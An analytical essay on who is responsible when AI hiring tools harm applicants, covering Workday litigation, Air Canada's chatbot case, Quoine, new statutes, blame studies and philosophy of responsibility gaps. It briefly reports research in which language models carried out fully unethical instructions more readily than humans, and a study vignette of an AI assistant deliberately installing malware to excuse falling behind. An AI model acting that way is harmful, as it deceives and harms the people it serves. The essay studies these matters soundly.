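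On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), called the company "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's claims that each customer configures the platform differently and that most never used the skills-matching feature. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the larger groups in March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

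### A chatbot as a separate entity

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the money. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

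The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it found that the airline had not. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot knew that its statement was false. The case was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts.

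In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) sees Workday's defence as the inverse of Air Canada's. The airline attributed a statement to its software, while Workday attributes the decisions to people at other companies. She thinks both are ways of avoiding accountability. Workday's defence is stronger on the facts because its customers are real employers that can turn features off or ignore them, though evidence would be needed to show how often they do.

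### The programmer's knowledge

Some claims depend on what one side knew, and when software acted alone, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. The program's designer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the program found too few other orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine caused such a shortage, and the program sold ether at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate, to customers whose own trades the platform had placed automatically.

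Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, but no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened.

A majority of the judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. The program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what its programmer had set it to do. They considered his state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and asked two things:

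- Did he know, or should he have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the fallback price?
- Did he mean to take advantage of such a mistake?

They concluded that he had not acted with that kind of knowledge or purpose, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken them by cancelling.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought after learning the circumstances of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

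### Whether this reasoning fits a language model

Like B2C2's program, the invented score model is deterministic, so the same resume always produces the same score. But B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoin, while an algorithm calculated the weight of −0.05 from past decisions. The developers knew which target variable they had picked and could have read the finished table. A court could therefore reasonably ask what they learned, or should have learned, from the table, which is a rather different question from what they meant the program to do.

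The programmer's knowledge is a much poorer guide with a language-model screener, mainly because the model produces sentences that nobody specified. It would still do so if developers removed most of its randomness, as they often can. Relevant knowledge is also spread over several organizations. The company that trained the model may know that it sometimes marks applicants down for employment gaps, the vendor may know which instructions the model receives, and the employer may know that many of its applicants are carers. Perhaps none of them foresaw the particular rejection.

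A court could adapt the majority's approach by asking what the people who deployed the model had learned about its behaviour by the time of the decision. The majority in *Quoine* already counted knowledge gained after the programming. But this test would reward companies that avoid testing their models, or that arrange for the results to be legally privileged. Mance's approach fits a language model better, because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the output. However, it replaces what somebody actually knew with what a reasonable person would have concluded, which makes the claim more like negligence.

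The trial judge in *Quoine* warned that the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. Neither the trial court nor the appeal court had to decide whether such software exists. The case also concerned contracts under Singapore law, so it is only an analogy for hiring disputes.

### Statutes on autonomy and oversight

California has limited the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and the plaintiff still has to prove her claim.

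California's employment regulations of October 2025 also cover companies that carry out an employer's traditional functions, including through automated systems. These regulations and the plaintiffs' latest complaint agree with Lin's ruling, but this is not the strong evidence for the agency theory that Chang takes it to be, because both came after the ruling and may have been based on it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

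The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including software for selecting job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act thus places the duty to understand on people, not on the software.

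These duties were due to start in August 2026. Montgomery reports that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone them for hiring systems until December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Montgomery argues that oversight is real only if someone can challenge, override or explain the system, and that reviewers often see a recommendation without the reasoning behind it. The invented employer's problem is more basic, because no recruiter opens a file that scores below 0.55. To find the applicant with the gap, an overseer would have to check a sample of rejected files as well as the candidates who went forward.

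### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intention, companies might escape it by using a program where they would once have used a person. They want courts to treat AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and to hold the people who design, deploy and use them responsible.

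They suggest two kinds of objective standard, both familiar in law. A court can presume that an actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever it actually intended. Or it can disregard intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability. A company that replaced a recruiter with a program would owe applicants at least as much care as before.

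One objection is that presuming intention would erase the distinction discrimination law deliberately draws between foreseeing a disparity and intending it. Suppose an employer gives applicants a difficult accounting test because the job requires accounting, and knows that one racial group passes less often. Under the precedents in *Mobley*, that knowledge does not mean the employer intends to discriminate. If a court presumed intention whenever a program's effects were foreseeable, the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination if software marked the test but not if a person did.

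Ayres and Balkin could answer that hiring calls for their other standard, since disparate-impact law already covers the employer's practice without a finding of intent. This is a good answer on liability, but the remedies differ. Under the main federal law on job discrimination, a plaintiff can win damages for emotional harm or punitive damages only if the discrimination was intentional. An applicant who proves only disparate impact can usually recover lost pay, and the court can order the employer to change its practice.

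## How people ascribe knowledge and blame to machines

Courts can settle many cases without deciding what a program knew, but jurors, rejected applicants and newspaper readers may still have opinions about it. Psychologists have tested how readily people say a machine knew what it was doing, and how much they blame it. Other experiments concern the people who work with such systems, because the software can change their decisions and their sense of responsibility.

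### The robot that polluted the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked people in the United States to judge a short story in which Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. For some participants Jarvis was an employee, for others a subcontracting firm, and for others "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". After excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too fast, the researchers had 513 participants.

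In the story, Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended with either a dry season, in which many local people fell seriously ill, or heavy rain, which diluted the fertilizer so that nobody fell ill. Each participant read one of the 12 versions, with about 43 people per version. They rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew he would pollute the water, wanted to, and did so intentionally.

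When the story stated that Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, participants agreed about as strongly for the robot as for the employee and the firm. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to hesitate over whether a robot really knows anything. Participants might have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a phone knows where it is. To check this, Stuart and Kneer showed them four sentences together, which said that Jarvis knew, "knew", had information, or was aware that the water would be polluted. Anyone speaking loosely about the robot should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information", but participants did not prefer either wording more for the robot than for the human.

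Each figure in the table is the share of the variation in moral ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| What the story varied | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Employee, firm or robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Whether people fell ill | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Knowledge therefore mattered far more than the type of agent. In most versions, people blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee, but they judged all three agents by much the same rule, which resembles the philosophers' epistemic condition.

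The finding about knowledge is weaker than it seems, because the story said that Jarvis knew. Participants who agreed that Jarvis knew may only have read carefully, and Stuart and Kneer also use these ratings to check that people had understood the story. The four sentences are a better test, though people who see four similar sentences together may rate them all similarly. The story also gave the robot a human name and called it "he", and Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have pictured a very advanced machine.

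A newspaper could write that an AI had rejected the invented applicant "knowing that she had been looking after her father", even though the score model received only the number 18. Many readers might accept this claim as easily as participants accepted the sentence about Jarvis.

### Less blame when people fell ill

People usually blame someone more when an action turns out badly. When the employee or the firm did not know about the pollution, participants blamed them more if people fell ill. But participants blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did, and the ratings for a robot that did not know tended in the same direction. Stuart and Kneer call this reversal the inverse outcome effect.

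They offer three possible explanations:

- After a serious harm, people want to find a human who is really responsible, so that somebody answers for it. If nobody has come to harm, they can blame the robot freely.
- People use blame to teach. After a lucky escape, they want the robot to be more careful next time, but after a real harm they want to change the behaviour of the human they see as its true cause.
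- People use blame to make an example of someone. Unplugging a guilty robot in public would not deter other robots, so people look for a human instead. Stuart and Kneer point out that this would not explain why they blame the robot so much when nobody falls ill.

They favour the explanation about finding a responsible human. It is plausible, but participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether those who blamed Jarvis less blamed anyone else at the company more.

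The effect itself is also uncertain. The p-values were 0.047 when the robot knew and 0.078 when it did not, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5 and 8 percent of the time. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for making two comparisons.

Participants also tended to rate the robot as knowing less when people fell ill, although the story described its knowledge in the same words. Stuart and Kneer think this explains the lower blame. But participants may have decided to blame someone else first, and then become less willing to say that the robot knew. In that case, ratings of a machine's knowledge would partly reflect people's views about who should answer for the harm.

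Related experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans in some cases and less harshly in others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. In the paper's own two experiments, participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work, then rated how likely the assistant was to do other immoral things. They judged a "chatbot assistant" more harshly than a human one, but when the assistant had a name and the story called it simply an AI, they judged it less harshly than a human with the same name. These ratings are not the same as blame, and the experiments do not repeat Stuart and Kneer's design, but they suggest that fairly small changes in a story can change whether people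 judge the machine or the human more harshly.

Manoli and colleagues also found that the named AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while the named human's misconduct didn't lower their opinion of humans. They cite earlier research on government welfare programmes, in which people generalized from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms more than from one official's mistake to other officials. A scandal like Michigan's might therefore make people distrust another agency's software, even if that software used quite different rules.

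### Outrage at discrimination in hiring

The fertilizer story stated what the robot knew, but people who hear about a real screening system usually have to guess at what lies behind its decisions. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). Their participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist systematically gave women lower ratings than men. In one of the eight studies, 770 people gave these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

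| Rating | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice as a motive | 59 | 75 |
| Intention not to hire women | 54 | 75 |
| Moral outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |

The difference in outrage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much prejudice people saw in the screener. The difference had not been statistically significant in the first 240 people, so the researchers recruited more, which makes this result a little less convincing. However, they found the same difference in five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination, though it was fairly small in the largest, which had about 1,500 people in Britain.

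Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and their weaker outrage at an algorithm. Perhaps they were surer that software is not motivated by prejudice against women, though the study did not test this.

People did care about who had made the software. When the story said that a company hostile to women had developed it, participants were about as outraged as they were at a human specialist. They were clearly less outraged when women ran the company and it paid men and women equally, although the algorithm had done the same thing to the same applicants. If the invented score model learned its penalty for gaps from past recruiters, a friendly team of developers would not help the woman it rejected, but might make the public more forgiving.

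People's outrage therefore depended heavily on whether they saw prejudice, though a disparate-impact claim does not require prejudice. In their last study, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to consider a company legally liable if an algorithm caused the discrimination.

Using an algorithm did not always improve a company's reputation. In another of the studies, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened resumes with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a human (11). After they heard about discrimination, their outrage rose to 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human. The rise was smaller for the algorithm, but the final figures did not differ significantly. An employer therefore can't count on escaping criticism by blaming its software.

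There is also evidence against the basic finding about prejudice. In four studies with 1,252 people, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found that participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing (*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*). Bigman worked on both projects, but the later conference summary does not explain the conflict, so it is unclear when people see more prejudice in software and when they see less.

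### Belief in autonomy and belief in feelings

Stories about AI often portray machines as both acting on their own and having feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that separated the two ideas. The experiments described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither.

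Describing the AI as sentient made people see more of a mind in it and increased their moral concern for AIs more than describing it as autonomous did, but the autonomous description made AI seem more threatening. Each description also made people more inclined to believe the other, with a stronger effect from sentience to autonomy. Participants in the fertilizer experiment read that the robot could make its own decisions, so some of them may have credited it with more of a mind than the story mentioned. Pauketat and colleagues did not measure blame, so we can't tell from their results whether believing an AI is sentient affects blame more than believing it is autonomous.

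People can hold a machine partly responsible without believing that it feels anything. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock. Yet they considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but less than a corporation or an adult human. Véliz would presumably say they were mistaken about the car, since she thinks moral agency requires sentience. Their ratings do not refute her, because most people could be wrong about what responsibility requires.

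### Why these ratings are not evidence that a machine knows

In most of these experiments, participants read a few sentences about an imaginary system and never saw it do anything, so their answers could reflect only those sentences and their existing beliefs about machines. In a study with 737 people, Bigman and colleagues showed that the wording can affect these answers. Every participant read about a screening algorithm that had learned from past applications and gave women lower ratings. One description presented it as a tool that computes which features are useful, while the other compared it to a human on a hiring committee, with tastes and opinions of its own. The average rating for prejudice was 46 with the first description and 60 with the second, but outrage hardly differed.

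Ordinary speakers decide what the word "know" means, so if most of them apply it literally to a robot, that is a reasonable argument against the claim that knowing is limited to humans by definition. But it does not show that a particular machine meets the conditions for knowing something. English speakers also decide what "pregnant" means, but surveying them would be a poor way to find out whether a particular horse is pregnant. Even a supporter of Dennett's intentional stance would ask whether ascribing a belief to the machine helps to predict what it does, not how many people ascribe it.

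The ratings are better evidence about how people will treat machines and the companies that use them. Stuart and Kneer argue that if many people blame machines, the habit will eventually matter morally and legally, even if it rests on a mistake. Bigman and colleagues worry that weaker outrage could reduce collective action against discrimination. For example, an applicant who thinks software cannot be prejudiced may be less likely to complain or to look for others it rejected. These are still predictions, because people who rate a story on a website may respond differently when deciding whether to file a complaint or what verdict to reach.

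### Overseers with only one option

People who supervise a system also judge their own part in its decisions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each one, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

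People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less. Among people with two, four or six actions, the number of actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

Someone with a single button has less control, so it is reasonable for her to feel that she caused less. The lower rating for knowledge is more surprising, because every group saw the same kind of videos and readings from the drone. Perhaps people try less hard to understand a situation when they have nothing to decide. The participants may also have felt that they couldn't have known about the crash, since the only available action had always been the right one until then. The ratings measure how much people felt they knew, and a test of what they had noticed might have given a different result.

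The restriction also had an advantage in the first nine rounds, when the AI never greyed out the correct action and the group with one option made the best decisions. Its members could have rejected that option, but that would not have saved the drone. People in all the groups rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. A recruiter who can only confirm the software's shortlist or leave the job unfilled faces a similar choice. The comparison is limited because the participants were amateurs and nobody depended on their decisions.

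### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

Even with a real choice, a reviewer may follow software too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It matters in hiring because a person often has the final say. In 2024, only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review, according to Resume Builder. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, who cite this figure in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether reviewers correct an AI system's racial bias.

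In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so a careful participant had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The first round had no AI recommendations, and the next three had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves, basing the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked resumes. After removing faulty rounds and those in which someone had picked the unqualified candidate, they had 1,526 decisions from 528 people.

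The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
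| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar.

Many participants may not have realized how much the AI influenced them. Even among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates reduced the probability of choosing more White candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. So a reviewer might sincerely say she ignored the software when she had followed it. Researchers detected this influence by varying the recommendations, and they can test a language model's stated reasons in a similar way.

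It would be unfair to call these people careless. The four good candidates were so evenly matched that following the AI did not lower the quality of their choices, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, one of which was neutral, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Most were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference. The results are strong evidence that checking recommendations one at a time will not remove a bias between groups, but they don't show that reviewers would accept a clearly worse candidate.

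Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the same experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with the influence of AI recommendations. That seems right for a rule that only requires a person to approve the software's choices. An employer could instead have recruiters choose before they see the recommendations, since people without recommendations treated the two groups about equally for high-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether recruiters would keep to their choices after seeing the AI's recommendations.

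### Asking a machine to do what one would not say

Managers can also use a machine to get a result they would be reluctant to ask for openly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had an incentive to cheat on a task and gave instructions to a machine that did the task for them. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people asked for more cheating when they could let the machine learn from examples or set it a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should do. This happened whether delegating was optional or required.

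Employers give instructions in both of these ways. A manager who would never write "reject people who cared for a relative" could train a score model on the choices of recruiters who distrusted employment gaps, or tell a language model to look for "uninterrupted commitment". She could later say truthfully that she had never asked anyone to reject carers. The experiments suggest that a vague instruction can make it easier to ask for something wrong, so a manager's failure to mention carers is weak evidence that she did not foresee what would happen to them. The experiments do not show that managers choose target variables to avoid making such requests openly, and most managers probably use past decisions because those are the records they have.

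Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with human agents who received written instructions. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

If the same holds in hiring, an employer that replaces its recruiters with a language model may lose people who, like Michigan's reluctant examiners, would have objected. A developer could train a screener to refuse some instructions, but the employer would have to test whether it refused instructions that were unfair but not openly dishonest.

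## Who is responsible when the system does not understand

When a language model carries out unfair instructions without objecting, it is an open question who is responsible for the results. One possibility is the model itself. Some philosophers have argued that a machine could be a moral agent, or have free will, without having a mind like a person's. But neither moral agency nor free will would be enough to make it responsible for what a rejection does to someone.

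### Moral agency without a mind

In a 2004 article, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined moral agency without reference to mental states. On their account, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules it follows. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. The definition's appeal is largely practical, because it lets people identify a piece of software as the source of a harm, and repair it or switch it off, without first finding a guilty person or settling whether the software thinks.

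Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent requires no understanding, and meeting it does not make a system responsible. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes their view that such an agent need not have "free will, mental states or responsibility". Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the level of description. The invented score model uses the same weights for every application, so it does not adapt. If the employer retrained it every year, the model and the retraining software together would adjust to new records and come closer to the definition. Calling them the source of the rejection might help an engineer, but it would not tell the applicant who owes her an explanation.

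### Free will without responsibility

List, a philosopher in Munich, sets a more demanding standard. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It can choose between different courses of action.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour well. He adapts this method from Dennett, but he treats a good explanation as evidence of real beliefs and choices, not as all there is to having them. Even if the system's circuits are deterministic, List thinks the relevant question is whether the system has options when we describe it as an agent. For example, his friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant, but he could still order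 it.

List excludes a simple chess computer because we can explain its behavior just as well with a fixed rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board. The invented score model fails for the same reason. A language-model screener is a better candidate, but it would be hard to show that it meets the third condition, because the beliefs it states may not control its ratings. List does not claim that any current system has free will.

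List also holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral cognition. Great apes probably have the first, in his sense, but largely lack the second. His account therefore requires moral understanding only for responsibility, and he does not say how much of it a responsible machine would need. The abilities Hills lists might be enough, but if Véliz is right, the machine would also have to be able to feel.

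### The comparison with companies

List points out that people already explain the behaviour of companies, which are a kind of artificial agent, in terms of choices. Economists suppose that a firm chooses whatever brings it the most profit. The philosopher Kendy Hess goes further and argues that companies act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. If an organization can be responsible without a brain, then a machine's lack of a brain is not enough to show that it can't be responsible.

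But a company, unlike a screening system, has employees who can understand why a policy hurts people, object to it, and explain it to those people afterwards. In Michigan, the examiners who thought fraud findings too punitive gave the agency a capacity for moral judgment that its software lacked. The comparison therefore removes one objection to the idea that machines can be responsible, but it doesn't show that any machine has the moral cognition List requires. It also doesn't excuse the people involved, because a company and the director who approved its unfair hiring policy may both be responsible for that policy.

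### The responsibility gap as an argument

If the machine is not responsible, then either some person is or nobody is. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn, it is sometimes nobody. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe three of his examples: a lift that adapts to its users and leaves an executive stranded, a program that wrongly tells people they have lung cancer, and a toy that injures a child while learning to find its way around a new home. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

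1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so nobody can control or foresee some of the things it does.
3. No person is therefore responsible for the harm that results.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Someone should answer for the harm.
6. There is therefore a harm for which someone should answer although nobody is responsible.

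The fifth premise matters because a lack of responsibility is not always a problem. For example, nobody thinks someone should be responsible for the movements of the planets.

The second premise is false for the invented score model, because anyone with its table of weights could have predicted its scores. It is also false for Michigan's fraud software, because people wrote its rules. A language-model screener usually has fixed weights too, so Matthias's reason for the premise does not quite fit it. But nobody can read those weights and predict what the model will write about a particular file, and that may be enough for his argument.

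A harm that nobody could have foreseen would test the replies to Matthias. Suppose the employer replaces the score model with a language-model screener. The model's developer, the vendor and the employer all test it carefully, including on resumes with long gaps. The invented applicant's resume says she is the treasurer of an amateur theatre group called the Embezzlers. The model treats this as an admission of fraud and rejects her. Nobody was careless, and no reasonable test would have caught the mistake.

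### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the first premise. He understands responsibility as answerability, the duty to give reasons. He argues that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen what happened.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he shrugged this off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and don't, the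 reason does not disappear, and you should take them tomorrow or at least apologize. In the same way, the driver's duty to prevent accidents still gives him something to do after an accident.

In the theatre case, the developer, the vendor and the employer all contributed to the rejection, and all had a duty to guard against unfair rejections. So on Kiener's view, all three are answerable to the applicant. They might truthfully answer that they had tested the model on thousands of resumes and missed this problem, and that a recruiter has now read her file.

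Most philosophers do not count this as moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, says that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. One can also agree that the driver owes the parents a conversation but deny that he is responsible for the death. Kiener replies that if people reliably answer for the harm their machines do, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. That is a good reply for the theatre case, where nobody did anything blameworthy, but it would be a poor one for Michigan, where the agency had warnings. Kiener accepts that blame may be right in such cases.

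His account also covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Nobody could have foreseen that the name of a theatre group would keep someone from getting a job, but anyone who uses a language model to screen resumes can foresee that it will misread some of them, so the people involved have a duty to guard against misreadings. If a system caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, it is hard to see how anyone could have had a duty to guard against it, and then nobody would meet Kiener's condition.

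Kiener sees a different difficulty. Too many people are responsible, and the applicant cannot question every engineer, tester, safety consultant and manager who contributed. Picking out one of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that a suitably placed person could solve this by declaring that she takes responsibility, which permits others to direct their questions to her. An employer could arrange this in advance by printing a manager's name on every rejection. The manager would need enough access to the system to give a real answer.

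### Tracing responsibility to whoever set the rules

In the competition essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions, which set the rules, from derivative decisions, which apply them. For example, a nurse in an emergency department follows the hospital's guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority, and she has a heart attack while waiting. The nurse did his job correctly. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible.

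This amounts to rejecting the second premise for any machine that only applies rules a person has set, because that person had control. The argument works well for Michigan's software but less well for the score model, because nobody decided that a month without a job should lower a score by 0.05. People did decide to copy the choices of past recruiters, and they could have checked what the model had learned from those choices.

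In the theatre case, nobody set a rule about the names of amateur groups, and the model inferred what the word meant. Alrawashdeh thinks nobody is responsible for a computer's original decisions, and concludes that computers should make only derivative ones. So she accepts Matthias's gap for some machines and treats it as a reason not to use them. She also admits that sometimes no one is responsible even when people set the rules, since even the best possible guidelines will fail some patients.

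Her proposal would be hard to apply to language-model screeners. Even a plain instruction like "rate relevant experience" leaves the model to decide whether the treasurer of a theatre group has relevant experience. If that counts as an original decision, employers could hardly use these models. If it does not, it is not obvious who set the rule for the treasurer's case.

### Responsibility through delegation

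Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes can neither control what a machine does nor foresee the harm, but denies that this excuses them. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control at that moment, but did have control when deciding to drink and drive. Porter argues that people who hand a decision to a machine also choose to give up control, and that responsibility for the results traces back to that choice. She therefore also rejects the first premise, because it requires control and foresight at the wrong time.

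This applies only where a machine takes over decisions. A washing machine does what its designers and user have specified, so nobody delegates a decision to it. Porter counts a system as a delegate if its instructions leave open what it will do. By this test, Michigan's software was closer to the washing machine, while a language-model screener is a delegate.

Porter traces the choice to delegate through three levels. In hiring, these would be, in order, the manager who switches the screener on, the regulators who approve such systems, and the developers who build and test them. All of them share responsibility in the sense that we may attribute the harm to them and judge their conduct. Porter thinks they also deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of the system did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

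In the theatre case, the rejection is therefore attributable to the manager and the developers, although neither could have predicted it. Nobody was negligent, so any blame depends on the screener's purpose. If it mainly saves recruiters' time, the employer benefits while applicants bear the risk of a mistake that no person will notice. An employer that had a recruiter review every application rejected for suspected dishonesty would have a much better defence.

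The comparison with the drunk driver is imperfect. People condemn the driver because she knew, or should have known, that drinking makes accidents likely, whereas the manager had evidence that the screener was reliable. Giving up control is not wrong in itself, since people do it whenever they take a taxi. But Porter needs the comparison only to show that a person can exercise control through an earlier choice. Under Porter's test, blame then depends on whether that choice was justified, which seems the right question to put to an employer.

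### What the vendor, the employer and the recruiter knew

The original score model is an easier case, because everything about it was foreseeable. Suppose a vendor built it from the employer's records, the employer set the cut-off at 0.55, and a recruiter interviews the applicants who pass.

| | Knew | Could have found out | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | the target variable and every weight | how the penalty for gaps affects carers | the target variable, the fields and the weights |
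| Employer | the cut-off, and that the software rejects some good candidates | how the software treats gaps, and what happens to the people it rejects | the cut-off, the checks on rejected files, and the choice of software |
| Recruiter | that she sees only some of the applicants | which kinds of people are missing, if she can open rejected files | very little, except by complaining to a manager |

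None of them knew about this applicant's father or her savings. But the vendor could see the weight of −0.05 and could easily have realized that many people with long gaps have been ill or have looked after someone. The employer could have learned about the penalty by asking. If it had asked and the vendor had lied, only the employer would have a good excuse.

The rejection depended on both the vendor's penalty and the employer's cut-off. The applicant would have passed if the penalty had been removed or the cut-off lowered to 0.40, but halving the penalty would have raised her score to only 0.52, which was still too low. Kiener calls this joint causation and holds that everyone who contributes to a harm in this way is answerable for all of it. Neither the vendor nor the employer can therefore settle the matter by pointing to the other's role, as Workday does when it says that its customers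 make the decisions.

Kiener treats an unused backup differently. Suppose the employer also had a simple filter that would have rejected anyone with a gap of more than six months, but the score model had already removed her. The filter's maker did not cause her rejection and is not answerable for it, but may have to answer for selling such a filter.

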